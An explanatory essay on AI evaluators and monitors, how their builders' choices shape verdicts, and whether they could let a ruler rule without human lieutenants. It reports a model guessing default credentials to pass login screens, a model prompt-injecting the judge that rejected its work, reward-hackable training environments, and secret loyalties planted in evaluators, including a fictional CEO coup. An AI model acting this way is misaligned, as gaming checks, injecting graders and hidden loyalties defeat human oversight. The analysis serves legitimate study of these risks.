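# The Power of Those Who Build AI Evaluators

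## How AI evaluators work and where their builders make choices

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, criticises, audits or monitors the work of other AI systems. Companies that develop large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use evaluators to train new models, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. They do so mostly because AI systems produce more work than people can check. Suppose one person directs 10,000 AI systems that together produce 1,000,000 items a day, such as pieces of code, legal memos or decisions on building permits. That person can read perhaps 100 of them with care, so only evaluators judge the other 999,900.

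The person in this example is a principal, the person or body whose wishes the AI systems should carry out. The 10,000 systems are worker models. The principal does a spot check by reading 100 items that evaluators have already judged. The people who train, instruct, test or maintain the evaluators are their builders.

In an ordinary ministry or company, the work that the person at the top doesn't read passes through lieutenants, subordinates who must be trusted to pass on orders, judge results and report honestly. Lieutenants can refuse or stall. A ruler, here someone who wants to hold political power with as few partners as possible, would gladly replace them with AI evaluators, but this may only swap many subordinates for the small technical staff who build the evaluators. How bad that swap is for the ruler depends a good deal on what the staff actually decide.

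### Scores, rubrics and critics

The oldest kind of evaluator still in wide use is the reward model, whose scores train a worker model. Its builders start with people. They show someone two answers to the same request and record which one that person prefers. Crowd workers still do this for Claude, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. (A system card is the long report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model.) The builders then train a model to give every answer a single number, $r$, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the human choice. The usual formula is

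$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to pick either. If A leads by 1 point, people should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, about 95%. The worker model is then trained without the humans. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the worker to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This training pushes the worker toward whatever the crowd workers tended to like, including what they liked by mistake.

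For coding and computer tasks, training scores often come from a program or another model that checks whether the worker got the job done, rather than from learned preferences. Here too, a fault in the scoring turns into a habit in the worker. Anthropic reports that in training Mythos 5.1, a small fraction of tasks opened on a login screen and supplied no password. The scoring unintentionally favoured attempts that got past the screen anyway, which gave the model a reason to guess common credentials such as "admin" and "admin123". Anthropic's staff noticed this by reading transcripts and built a separate test for it. Every production Claude model they ran tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more drastic workarounds in about 20% of runs.

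A judge model needs no preference data. The builder writes a rubric, gives it to a general language model along with the item to be judged, and asks for a score or a yes or no. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the company announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners, describes a suite of more than 100 coding tasks. Its rubric rates the worker from 0 to 10 on instruction following, safety, verification, efficiency, adaptability and honesty. Each heading comes with a question, which for honesty is whether the worker bases its claims on what its tools returned or makes results up. All three models that Anthropic compared scored close to the maximum on honesty, so this part of the rubric no longer separates them.

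A judge model can also act as a gate that accepts or rejects work, which gives the worker a reason to get around it. During early internal use of Mythos Preview, a judge rejected a coding submission from a version of the model several times, partly for good reasons and partly because of a software fault. The model responded with a prompt injection, adding text to its submission that was meant to act as an instruction to the judge. Anthropic counted fewer than ten such attempts and thought the trick was too crude to fool most models.

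Critics leave the verdict to a human. The best-known early one was OpenAI's CriticGPT of 2024, a version of GPT-4 trained to write notes on faults in code from ChatGPT. To create the training data, contractors inserted bugs into code by hand and wrote the notes a good reviewer would have written. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also invented problems, though people working with it invented fewer than it did alone. OpenAI could set the critic to list more problems, but more of them would be false, so somebody had to choose the setting.

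Developers have mostly replaced specialist critics such as CriticGPT with general models, which are now good enough to do the job from written instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic published Claude Mythos 5's review of the company's draft chapter on the alignment of Mythos 5.1 (roughly, whether the model does what its developers intend). One of the review's criticisms was that the draft's list of weaknesses in the testing omitted some gaps that staff knew about, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. The review found no material misrepresentation. Anthropic agreed with its broad conclusions and explained the omissions, two of which were observations from outside partners that it needed permission to describe.

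A critic can help a principal with a million items read 100 of them better, but it does nothing for the other 999,900. In practice, developers stack evaluators so that one of them selects what humans look at. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and scored each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and some of the transcripts behind them. Opus 4.6 and its instructions therefore directed the researchers' attention, which is close to a real-life version of the 10,000-worker example.

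### The auditor: Anthropic's automated behavioural audit

The evaluators described so far assess work they are given. An auditor instead sets up situations in which a model might misbehave, and a judge model scores what happens. The fullest public description is of the automated behavioural audit that Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview.

The audit starts from about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. They cover attempts to misuse the model, chances for it to misbehave on its own initiative, ordinary use, and oddities meant to surprise. An investigator model takes a description and acts out the scenario with the model under test, or target. It can write the target's standing instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, and write part of the target's response to see whether it continues in the same way. It can also rewind and try again, so one session may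 hold dozens of conversations. Some sessions run on real but isolated computers, a few with copies of Anthropic's internal code. A separate judge model then reads everything and scores the target on several dozen dimensions, including user deception, sycophancy (flattery and the like), reckless use of tools, and whether the target's private reasoning matches what it did. Two investigator models each worked through the whole list, giving about 2,300 sessions per model tested.

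Later cards kept this design but changed nearly all of its details. By September the audit had grown to about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 sessions, with Mythos 5 as the judge and both Mythos 5 and a variant without safety training as investigators. Anthropic also listed the audit's blind spots, including that most sessions are in English and that very long tasks and groups of models working together get limited coverage. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts its audit at roughly 2,000 scenarios, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the testing now included longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still included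 the audit.

Outsiders can inspect part of this. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool with a similar design and a smaller set of scenarios. Anthropic keeps its internal list private so that the scenarios don't leak into training data and teach future models to recognise the test. This reason seems good, but a builder with something to hide could use it equally well.

*Correction: the garbled sentence just above should read, "The reason is a good one, and it would serve equally well for a builder with something to hide."*

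### What the builder decides

The builders of every evaluator choose its base model, the general model that further training or instructions turn into an evaluator. Anthropic used to use a variant of an older model as the investigator, to lower the risk of a model grading its own work leniently. But Mythos Preview was so much better at drawing out bad behaviour that the company ran the audit twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview examining itself. The choice changed the precise findings but not the overall trends between models. Anthropic saw no self-favouring, though judge models in other settings sometimes favour their own family.

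The builder of a reward model also picks the pairs of answers and the people who compare them, and the builder of an auditor picks the scenarios. To study reckless behaviour, Anthropic had its investigator continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had already gone wrong. The company pointed out that this creates a bias, because a new model that behaved just as badly in different situations would look safer than it is.

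A few words in the rubric can change what an evaluator flags. In April the published definition of sycophancy was unprompted "excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". By September it was "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Only the September wording covers a model that grovels after a small mistake. Exclusions can also change what gets flagged. When Anthropic had Opus 4.8 flag training transcripts in which the worker reasoned about a hidden grader, it told the rater to ignore cases where the task itself mentioned grading. The company checked that the pattern held when those cases were treated differently. A principal would want to see that check but would rarely think to ask for it.

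Choosing a cut-off is a separate decision from choosing what to measure. For Mythos 5.2, a judge scored evidence from the model's internal activity on a scale from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reported the share of transcripts scoring 6 or higher. That share was 43% for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model treats its situation as a test (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A transcript reaches 6 only if the evidence ties the awareness to a concrete choice, so the figure excludes transcripts in which the model recognises the test but does nothing differently. A lower cut-off that included them would also be defensible, but it would answer a different question. Builders sometimes publish no cut-off. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic reports rising scores on biological risk without making clear what score would have triggered its next threshold.

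Suppose a judge model scores the principal's million daily items from 0 to 10, the pass mark is 6, and 2% of items score exactly 6. A builder who raises the pass mark to 7 flips 20,000 items a day from pass to fail. A random spot check of 100 items would contain about two of them, and both would look like close calls. Changing the wording of a criterion can also flip results. The criterion "The inspection report mentions every known fault" fails a report that leaves out a hairline crack. If the builder adds "that affects safety", the same report may pass, depending on whether the judge model classes the crack as a safety issue.

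Evaluators also need updates, because one that works well now may become inadequate as the models it evaluates improve. The faulty login tasks got through partly because Anthropic had checked its training tasks against older models that were too weak to find the loopholes, and partly because nobody rechecked the old tasks after the checks improved. A later review found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic pulled them from future training until it could improve them.

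Finally, the builder chooses the test meant to show that the evaluator works. Readers can easily conclude too much from such a test. Three days after publishing its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) amended it to clarify that its red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to defeat the monitoring system, had covered only one key component of that system. Tests of the model being evaluated can also mislead. Anthropic spent 24 hours on an alignment review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, and found no reason to delay this. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. Anthropic attributed this partly to its auditor's difficulty simulating very long sessions.

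### Three powers that come with the job

It helps to separate three things that control over these decisions lets a builder do, because a principal would notice them in different ways.

One choice builders make is what counts as good work, and they may make it openly. The September audit includes a dimension, absent from the April list, for "undermining liberal democracy". A model scores badly on it if it willingly helps with coup planning, election tampering or politically motivated surveillance. Anthropic publishes the definition. If a ruler took over this audit unchanged, it would penalize models for obeying some of the ruler's own orders. The ruler could demand a new rubric, but somebody would have to write it and confirm that the evaluator follows it.

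An evaluator can also covertly favour someone. The rubric stays the same, but the evaluator departs from it in a few cases, for instance because a builder has given it a secret loyalty, an undisclosed tendency to serve a particular person or group. The principal is much less likely to catch this than a shifted pass mark. If the evaluator wrongly passes 50 chosen items a day out of a million, a daily random check of 100 items will include one of them about once every 200 days, and the principal must still recognise it as wrong.

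The builder's remaining power is to withhold the service. If the evaluators stop, the principal can halt the workers or let 999,900 items a day through unjudged. Public examples so far involve models that do work, not evaluators, but the same mechanism applies. In June 2026 Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had limited how well the models would help build frontier language models, and users would not be notified. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible, in a statement to WIRED that Willison quotes. Quietly degrading a service in this way falls between withholding it and covert favour. It can do damage, but it gives the builder no bargaining power because the other side must know about a threat for it to work.

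Someone other than the builder may decide to withhold access. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that customers lost access to both models on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. The page is third-party documentation, so it is a fairly weak source for the details. If that account is right, a government could shut off a service through the company that ran it. A ruler at the head of that government could then cut off evaluators that a ruler in another country was renting.

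## The view that AI evaluators free a ruler from human lieutenants

Even with all these risks from builders, a ruler could still benefit from replacing human lieutenants with AI evaluators, because lieutenants pose the same risks. They apply their own standards, favour their friends and sometimes quit, and a large state employs thousands of them. Relying on a small technical staff looks preferable, and the strongest version of the view holds that a ruler could eventually need hardly anyone. The argument starts with why rulers have needed partners so far.

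### Why rulers have needed partners

Political scientists' best-known answer is selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues summarize in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001). They assume that leaders want to stay in office and ask whom a leader must keep happy to do so. The selectorate is everyone with a chance of becoming one of the leader's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power. If enough of its members defect to a rival and the leader can't quickly replace them, the rival takes over. In a democracy the coalition includes millions of voters. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but his power depended on the Republican Guard and a clan of close kinsmen.

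Leaders can win support with public goods, such as courts and schools, which benefit everybody, or with private goods, such as business privileges and protection from the law, which go only to the coalition. Private goods come to almost nothing per person when they are split among millions of supporters, so good policy is the cheaper way to please a coalition of that size. Bribery works better when there are only a hundred supporters.

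Each of the hundred can demand about as much as a rival's offer is worth to them. Suppose the ruler has $1 billion a year to hand out. A rival could promise every defector an equal share of $10 million, but the rival also needs only 100 people and may choose others. If 1,000 people could fill the 100 places, a defector has about a 1 in 10 chance of getting one, so the promise is worth about $1 million. The ruler can keep all 100 loyal by paying each slightly more than that, which costs about $100 million and leaves about $900 million.

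Now suppose the ruler finds a way to manage with 5 supporters. An equal share is now $200 million. If any of the same 1,000 people could fill the five places, a defector's chance is 1 in 200, the rival's promise is still worth about $1 million, and the ruler's total bill drops to $5 million. If only 10 people could fill them, the chance is 1 in 2. Each supporter can then hold out for about $100 million, and the bill is $500 million. In general, with a budget $R$, a coalition of size $W$ and a pool of size $S$,

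$$\text{price of one supporter} \approx \frac{R}{W} \times \frac{W}{S} = \frac{R}{S}$$

and the total bill is about $R \times W/S$. This is much simpler than the real theory. It ignores later years and treats supporters as interchangeable people who care only about money. But it does give the theory's main advice to a ruler, which is to need few people and to draw them from a large pool. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the Soviet Union as an example. Nearly any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership always had substitutes ready for a disloyal insider.

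The theory's statistical evidence is more open to dispute than its logic. Its originators attribute to coalition size most of the effects that other scholars attribute to democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, object that their method suffers from omitted variable bias, meaning that some of the effects attributed to coalition size may come from a factor the analysis leaves out. The argument about AI doesn't depend on the disputed result, only on the more modest claim that a ruler owes less to supporters who are few or easy to replace.

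### A workforce that answers to one person

The fullest argument that AI could shrink the coalition to almost nothing is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and a broad workforce to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. Advanced AI would make it technically feasible to replace them with systems that are "singularly loyal" to one person, meaning roughly that they follow that person's instructions ahead of anyone else's and, if necessary, ahead of the law. Unlike the secret loyalties described earlier, a singular loyalty can be completely open, and a president could announce it as policy.

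Davidson and his two co-authors have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and public administration. They also include robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers, because a ruler who has such AI but relies on human soldiers still has to worry about the army.

They don't expect this kind of obedience by default, because public scrutiny would push developers toward systems that follow the law. But heads of state and company executives already have authority over the institutions that would use these systems, and an obedient workforce suits them even if they never think of a coup. Developers would also struggle to specify what a system should do when, for example, authorities disagree about what is legal. In one illustration, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction.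 Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. Nobody in the illustration is planning a coup, but the company has lost the people who might have refused a legal but unethical order.

Subordinates also limit a ruler in ways less visible than refusal. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson says that people who want to seize power today can rarely be brazen about it. They need an ideology or justification that their supporters can rally behind, which rules out some moves. Davidson also mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was widespread and the country couldn't function well without everyone else's cooperation. With sufficiently powerful AI, the soldiers might have replaced the people who wouldn't cooperate.

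According to Forethought, a coup leader could replace even the closest allies with AI after taking power. A ruler has to keep working to hold the loyalty of human supporters, who grow ambitious and look for a successor when the ruler falls ill. A regime that trusted a particular model could store a copy and keep renewing its workforce from it for decades. The public would lose leverage too. Governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their taxpayers, and a government that lived on the output of AI systems would be in a similar position, with much less to fear from strikes.

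At least one developer says it wants the opposite of singular loyalty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its models to have. One passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* discusses this passage as a case of conscientious objection. A ruler who bought such a model would have another subordinate who might refuse. This is a serious inconvenience for the ruler, but it doesn't refute the view, because another developer can leave out the training to refuse.

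### What evaluators can take over from lieutenants

The argument so far has been about workers in general, but lieutenants do a more specific job, which a recent business plan describes well. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha explain how Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, hopes to do without permanent middle managers. They trace management back to the Roman army, where 8 soldiers shared a tent under one leader, 80 men made a century, 480 a cohort and about 5,000 a legion. The commander at each level gathered information from below and relayed decisions from above. The army needed so many levels because one person can effectively manage only about three to eight others.

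If the principal's 10,000 workers in the earlier example were human and nobody managed more than eight people, the principal would need 1,250 supervisors, 157 managers above them, 20 above those and 3 at the top, or 1,430 lieutenants in all. News of faulty work would pass through four people on its way to the principal. If each of them passed bad news on 90% of the time, about a third of it would never arrive.

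AI systems could replace the 1,430, but evaluators would do only part of the work:

| Task | What a lieutenant does | What happens in an AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on orders | Turns a general wish into instructions for each unit | Worker models get the principal's own words, perhaps with details from a planning model |
| Judging results | Decides whether the work is good enough | An evaluator scores every item |
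| Reporting | Tells the principal what happened, including the bad news | An evaluator picks out and summarises what the principal should see |
| Discipline | Rewards, warns and dismisses people | An evaluator's scores determine which worker models to retrain or switch off |

Evaluators take over almost all of the judging and reporting, and a ruler probably gains most from the change in reporting. A lieutenant who reports on a unit is usually also responsible for it, so has a reason to make it look good. An evaluator that reads the work directly bypasses all four layers. Evaluators take over only part of the discipline, since somebody or something has to act on the scores.

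Block wants AI to do much of this for a company of humans. Its staff work remotely, so their decisions, designs, code and problems are already recorded. AI would use those records to maintain a continuous picture of what the company is building and what is stuck, and share it with everyone who needs it. But Dorsey and Botha would still keep quite a few people. Specialists build and operate the systems, other staff take charge of a problem for a limited time (90 days in one example), and "player-coaches" do technical work while helping colleagues develop. Humans also handle ethical decisions, novel situations and the highest-stakes calls. Block is at an early stage, and Dorsey and Botha expect parts of the plan to break. Fortune (2026) reports that other companies also want fewer middle managers and points to Amazon, which cut 14,000 corporate jobs. Such cuts show what companies want, but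 they are poor evidence that AI can do the managers' work.

A ruler has a harder problem than Block does, because some of a state's work is coercion. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but not the same power to enforce. The people who enforce their orders can shirk, defect or disobey. For example, an evaluator may identify a protest's organiser in seconds, but a police officer still has to make the arrest.

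An AI evaluator also depends on the people who supply its inputs. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, which deals with systems that predict political threats, notes that officials and party loyalists have incentives to manipulate the metrics. The same problem would affect an evaluator that scores building inspections from human inspectors' reports, because it can judge only what the inspectors chose to type. The view therefore works best where AI does the work from start to finish on computers, so a ruler could probably automate the permit office long before the police.

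Partial automation would still weaken the lieutenants who remain. If an AI system could do a provincial governor's job passably well, a rival who seized power wouldn't need the governor either. By the arithmetic of selectorate theory, the governor then has a smaller chance of a place in the rival's coalition and can demand less for staying loyal. An evaluator can also compare the governor's reports with the province's records. The ruler gets both benefits without dismissing anybody. This is the most realistic version of the view, since it requires neither robot soldiers nor a fully automated state.

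### The company head who avoids asking the engineers

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is set at OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the field of AI. By July 2027, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI coders. Its chief executive expects the government to step in soon and can't bear to be pushed aside. He starts to wonder whether the company's AI systems could be secretly loyal to him.

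In an ordinary company the idea would end there, because he lacks the technical expertise to do it himself and isn't comfortable asking any of his engineers for something that might be treason. But the company's current model, Agent-3, already does most of its AI research and development, and he has private access to a version that never refuses a request. In August he gives Agent-3 the order, and the next model, Agent-4, comes into use with a hidden loyalty to him that nobody else notices.

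The government does set up an oversight committee and take away his special access, but by then the models are working for him. Agent-4 passes the loyalty on to Agent-5, rival American projects lose their computing power to OpenBrain, and Agent-5 spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. The chief executive ends up as the real power behind a president whose authority exists only in law. The story is about as favourable to the view as it could be, because the engineers who would once have had a veto are never consulted.

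Yet he still needs some help from people. His own permissions don't cover everything Agent-3 needs, so he asks "a few submissive employees" on the security and alignment teams to grant the rest, telling them it is for a confidential investigation into insider threats. In the numerical example, supporters could name a price because they knew what their support was worth. These employees don't know what they are helping with, so they ask for nothing in return, even though their help is worth almost any price to him. Still, any of them could have refused or mentioned the request to a colleague. He later fills the president's circle of advisers with people loyal to him, as rulers have traditionally done.

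AI Futures Project discusses in a note whether he would do better with a small group of conspirators. More people on the inside would mean more ways to carry out the plan and fewer potential whistleblowers, but powerful AI may make human allies largely unnecessary. It adds that many of today's prominent authoritarian regimes look like one-person takeovers in which the dictator used human "pawns" who knew little of the overall plan. If so, the submissive employees in the story are plausible. They are the members of the winning coalition who are still needed once AI does the skilled work, a handful of people whose cooperation matters a great deal for a short time.

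The scenario is fiction, so it can show only that its steps fit together. The team's guesses range from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI systems don't take over themselves. The plot also makes some generous assumptions, namely that one company has a commanding lead, that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, and that nobody can confidently check what goals a system has. The project admits that the last two are somewhat at odds. It also warns that the chief executive himself can't inspect the goals of the systems he relies on.

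### Why the ruler would need to trust the evaluator

Some critics deny that an AI system can be loyal at all. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a regime can detain a human but can't meaningfully put a language model on trial. On this account, AI agents also lack the emotions and fears that make punishment work on people.

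Defenders of the view can fairly reply that rulers need threats because lieutenants have plans of their own. If training makes a system dependable, the ruler loses nothing by being unable to jail it. But the ruler would have to know that the system is dependable, and the usual ways of judging a subordinate are not much help. A ruler may have known a lieutenant for twenty years and knows roughly what the lieutenant wants and fears, but has no comparable basis for judging an evaluator.

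The argument about singular loyalty is mostly about workers, but a ruler with a million items a day to check relies on an evaluator to learn whether the workers are obeying. Forethought can leave open whether the ruler's trust is justified, because its subject is the danger to everyone else, and a ruler who trusts the wrong system is still dangerous to the public. As it points out, someone could stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and the coup might well succeed until the systems seized power themselves. But to be free of lieutenants, the ruler must be right about the evaluator. That requires good reason to believe that it applies the ruler's standards and reports what it finds, even on the rare days when someone else would gain if it didn't. The ruler's own spot check covers one item in 10,000, so most of that reason has to come from somewhere else.

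## The view that dependence moves to the people who build the evaluators

On this second view, AI evaluators move a ruler's dependence from thousands of officials to perhaps a few dozen engineers, whose work the ruler probably understands less well than the officials' work. The engineers who built an evaluator are the obvious people to ask about it, but a ruler who takes their word depends on them as he would on lieutenants.

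Leaders of AI companies already depend heavily on evaluators. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed about who reviews the work of their internal AI agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, which is one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of these, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised them, so a person looks at roughly one transcript in a million. The principal in the earlier example reads one item in 10,000, a share about 100 times larger.

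Reading one in a million may be enough if the monitors pick out the right ones. If they don't, the executives have few other ways of finding out, and the people who maintain the monitors are best placed to notice.

### The master and the expert

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, described much the same predicament with civil servants in the engineers' place. He argued in *Economy and Society* (English translation, 1968) that a political "master", whether a king, a president, a parliament or the voters, is always in the position of a "dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials.

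One of Weber's examples is Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, who issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. Weber writes that the decrees failed because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. He gives the story one sentence, and Prussian landowners had their own reasons to keep their serfs, so the officials may not have been the only cause. Still, the story shows the kind of power he had in mind, since the officials could block the king's orders without overthrowing him or even arguing with him.

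AI worker models would solve this problem if they carried out decrees as written, but the ruler would still need to check that they had. Frederick could visit a village and see that the peasants were still serfs. A ruler whose worker models produce a million items a day would rely on the evaluator's report, which the evaluator's builders understand best.

Weber also thought that an absolute monarch depends more on officials, in some ways, than a constitutional one does. A constitutional king can use criticism from parliament and the public to control his officials, while an absolute monarch learns about the officials only from the officials themselves. This is a problem for a ruler who wants as few partners as possible. The ruler may find the 1,430 lieutenants who might supervise a human workforce of 10,000 a nuisance, but they also gossip, complain about each other and sometimes reveal what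 a colleague is hiding. A ruler who replaces them with one evaluator loses all those informants.

Officials increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. Weber accepted that diplomacy and war require some secrecy, but he thought officials defended it far beyond such cases. Evaluator builders can likewise justify secrecy by pointing to the danger of leaked test scenarios. Weber also remarked that secrets are safer in a firm's books than in government files, so the ruler will find out even less if the builders work for a private company.

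### Reading the rubric

Reading an evaluator's instructions isn't enough to show that it can be trusted, although a ruler might reply that nobody can do even that with a civil servant. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, explained why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his lecture for the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Programmers write code as text that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns that text into instructions that a machine can run. Thompson pointed out that an untrustworthy compiler can add something harmful during this step, so a reader who checks every line of the original text won't find it.

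His moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The lecture's subtitle suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is clean.

An evaluator's rubric is like the source code that Thompson's programmer reads. The ruler can read every word of the rubric, but a model applies it, and if a builder has trained that model to treat a few cases differently, the rubric won't show it. The ruler is worse off than Thompson's programmer in one way, because an expert can at least start by reading the compiler's own source code, whereas nobody can read a language model's billions of numbers as instructions. But the ruler may also have an advantage, because training is less precise than programming. A builder who tries to train a narrow habit into a model may produce a broader one that people notice.

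A compiler can be checked, but not just by reading its source code. A note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture cites a doctoral dissertation that describes a countermeasure. Thompson himself turned to law and social pressure, and wanted breaking into a computer system to carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house. A ruler who had taken power illegally would have difficulty relying on either law or social pressure.

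### What a secret loyalty is

The worst thing a builder could plant in an evaluator is probably a secret loyalty. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or other affected people. They call that actor the principal, but "beneficiary" is less confusing because the person in charge is also a principal.

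Each part of the definition excludes something. A judge model that happens to prefer answers from its own model family is biased, but nobody made it so on purpose. xAI described its model Grok's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views as unintended, which would exclude that case too. A model that favours one political side in general has no specific beneficiary. The singular loyalty that a president might announce as policy is not secret. Kwon and colleagues argue in their conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones escape all three and so require technical defences.

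Secret loyalties also vary in how often they affect the model's behavior and how much the model decides for itself. A loyalty may take effect only when a specific signal is present, or the model may look for opportunities to act on it in everything it handles. The model's discretion ranges from taking one fixed action to doing whatever would serve the beneficiary best. An evaluator with a narrow loyalty might approve every building permit application from one company. One with a broad loyalty might mark down reports that embarrass the beneficiary, praise officials who are useful to the beneficiary, and otherwise behave impeccably. Researchers have already trained narrow loyalties into openly available models, but whether they can reliably produce broad ones is still an open question.

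Kwon and colleagues focus mostly on the models that do the work, but they warn that an attacker with access to the training process could also compromise the monitor.

A loyal evaluator could do a lot for its beneficiary while giving only defensible verdicts. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly argue that because many government offices rely on the same few models to draft memos and summarise evidence, a company can multiply its power by nudging the outputs only slightly. With an evaluator, the nudges would go into the close calls. In the earlier example, 20,000 items a day scored exactly at the pass mark. If 1% of those affect the beneficiary, and the evaluator always decides them in the beneficiary's favour, that is 200 verdicts a day, or 73,000 a year. Any that turned up in a spot check would look like ordinary close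 calls.

### What it costs to keep a supervisor honest

Rulers have often paid officials well when they doubted their honesty, and economists have modelled how much pay is needed. The standard model comes from a 1986 paper by Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In it, an agent works for a principal and knows something the principal doesn't, such as that the job is easier than it looks. A supervisor sometimes finds proof of this, and the agent can offer a bribe to keep it hidden. The bribe stands for any sort of favour, such as a lucrative job, as the committee for the Nobel Prize (2014) explains. To see the proof, the principal must offer a reward worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent's bribe.

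Suppose that hiding some slack is worth 10 to the agent, in thousands of dollars, say. The agent will then pay up to 10 for silence. But a bribe usually loses value on the way, because the two of them have to conceal it or because the supervisor gets a favour instead of cash. Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, where they compare two ways of regulating a monopoly, make the choice between them depend partly on the size of this loss. If half the value disappears, the supervisor gains only 5 from the bribe, and a reward of 5 is enough to keep the supervisor honest. In symbols, if hiding the slack is worth $D$ and a share $k$ of any bribe survives the transfer, the reward $s$ has to satisfy

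$$s \ge kD = 0.5 \times 10 = 5$$

With 10,000 agents, each with a supervisor and some slack to hide, the principal must pay 50,000 in total to keep the supervisors honest. If one evaluator replaces the supervisors and its builder is treated as the supervisor, hiding all the slack is worth 100,000. Half of any bribe is still lost, so the builder needs a reward of 50,000, the same total as before. But someone who wanted to hide slack across the whole workforce would now need only one corrupt agreement instead of 10,000.

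A hypothetical example shows why the number of agreements matters. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks is 63% if someone corrupts just 100 of the supervisors, but 1% if they corrupt the builder instead.

Concentration has advantages for the ruler as well. One builder is easier to watch than 10,000 supervisors, and a bribe of 100,000 is harder to conceal than one of 10. If the bribe loses 80% of its value to concealment, the ruler needs to pay a reward of only 20,000. But if the bribe is paid in company shares and loses only 20%, the reward rises to 80,000.

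The ruler could also reduce the gain from hiding information, which the Nobel Prize committee describes as the alternative to a bigger reward. A government that fears collusion between a regulator and a firm can reimburse more of the firm's costs, so that the firm gains less by pretending that its costs are high. The firm then has less reason to be efficient. Similarly, a ruler could let promotions, budgets and training depend less on the evaluator's scores. Halving the stakes would halve the necessary reward, but it would also make the evaluator less useful to the ruler.

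The analogy with Tirole's model fails in several places. Worker models don't have money or careers, so the bribe has to come from a person who gains from their misconduct, such as a minister or a foreign government. If the builder gains, there is no bribe. Tirole's supervisor can suppress proof but can't forge it, whereas a builder can make an evaluator fail good work as well as pass bad work. The principal in the model also knows what to pay for, because the supervisor hands over proof, but a builder may have no proof to give. If an evaluator reports no disloyalty, the ruler can't tell from the report whether there was none or a builder taught the evaluator to overlook it.

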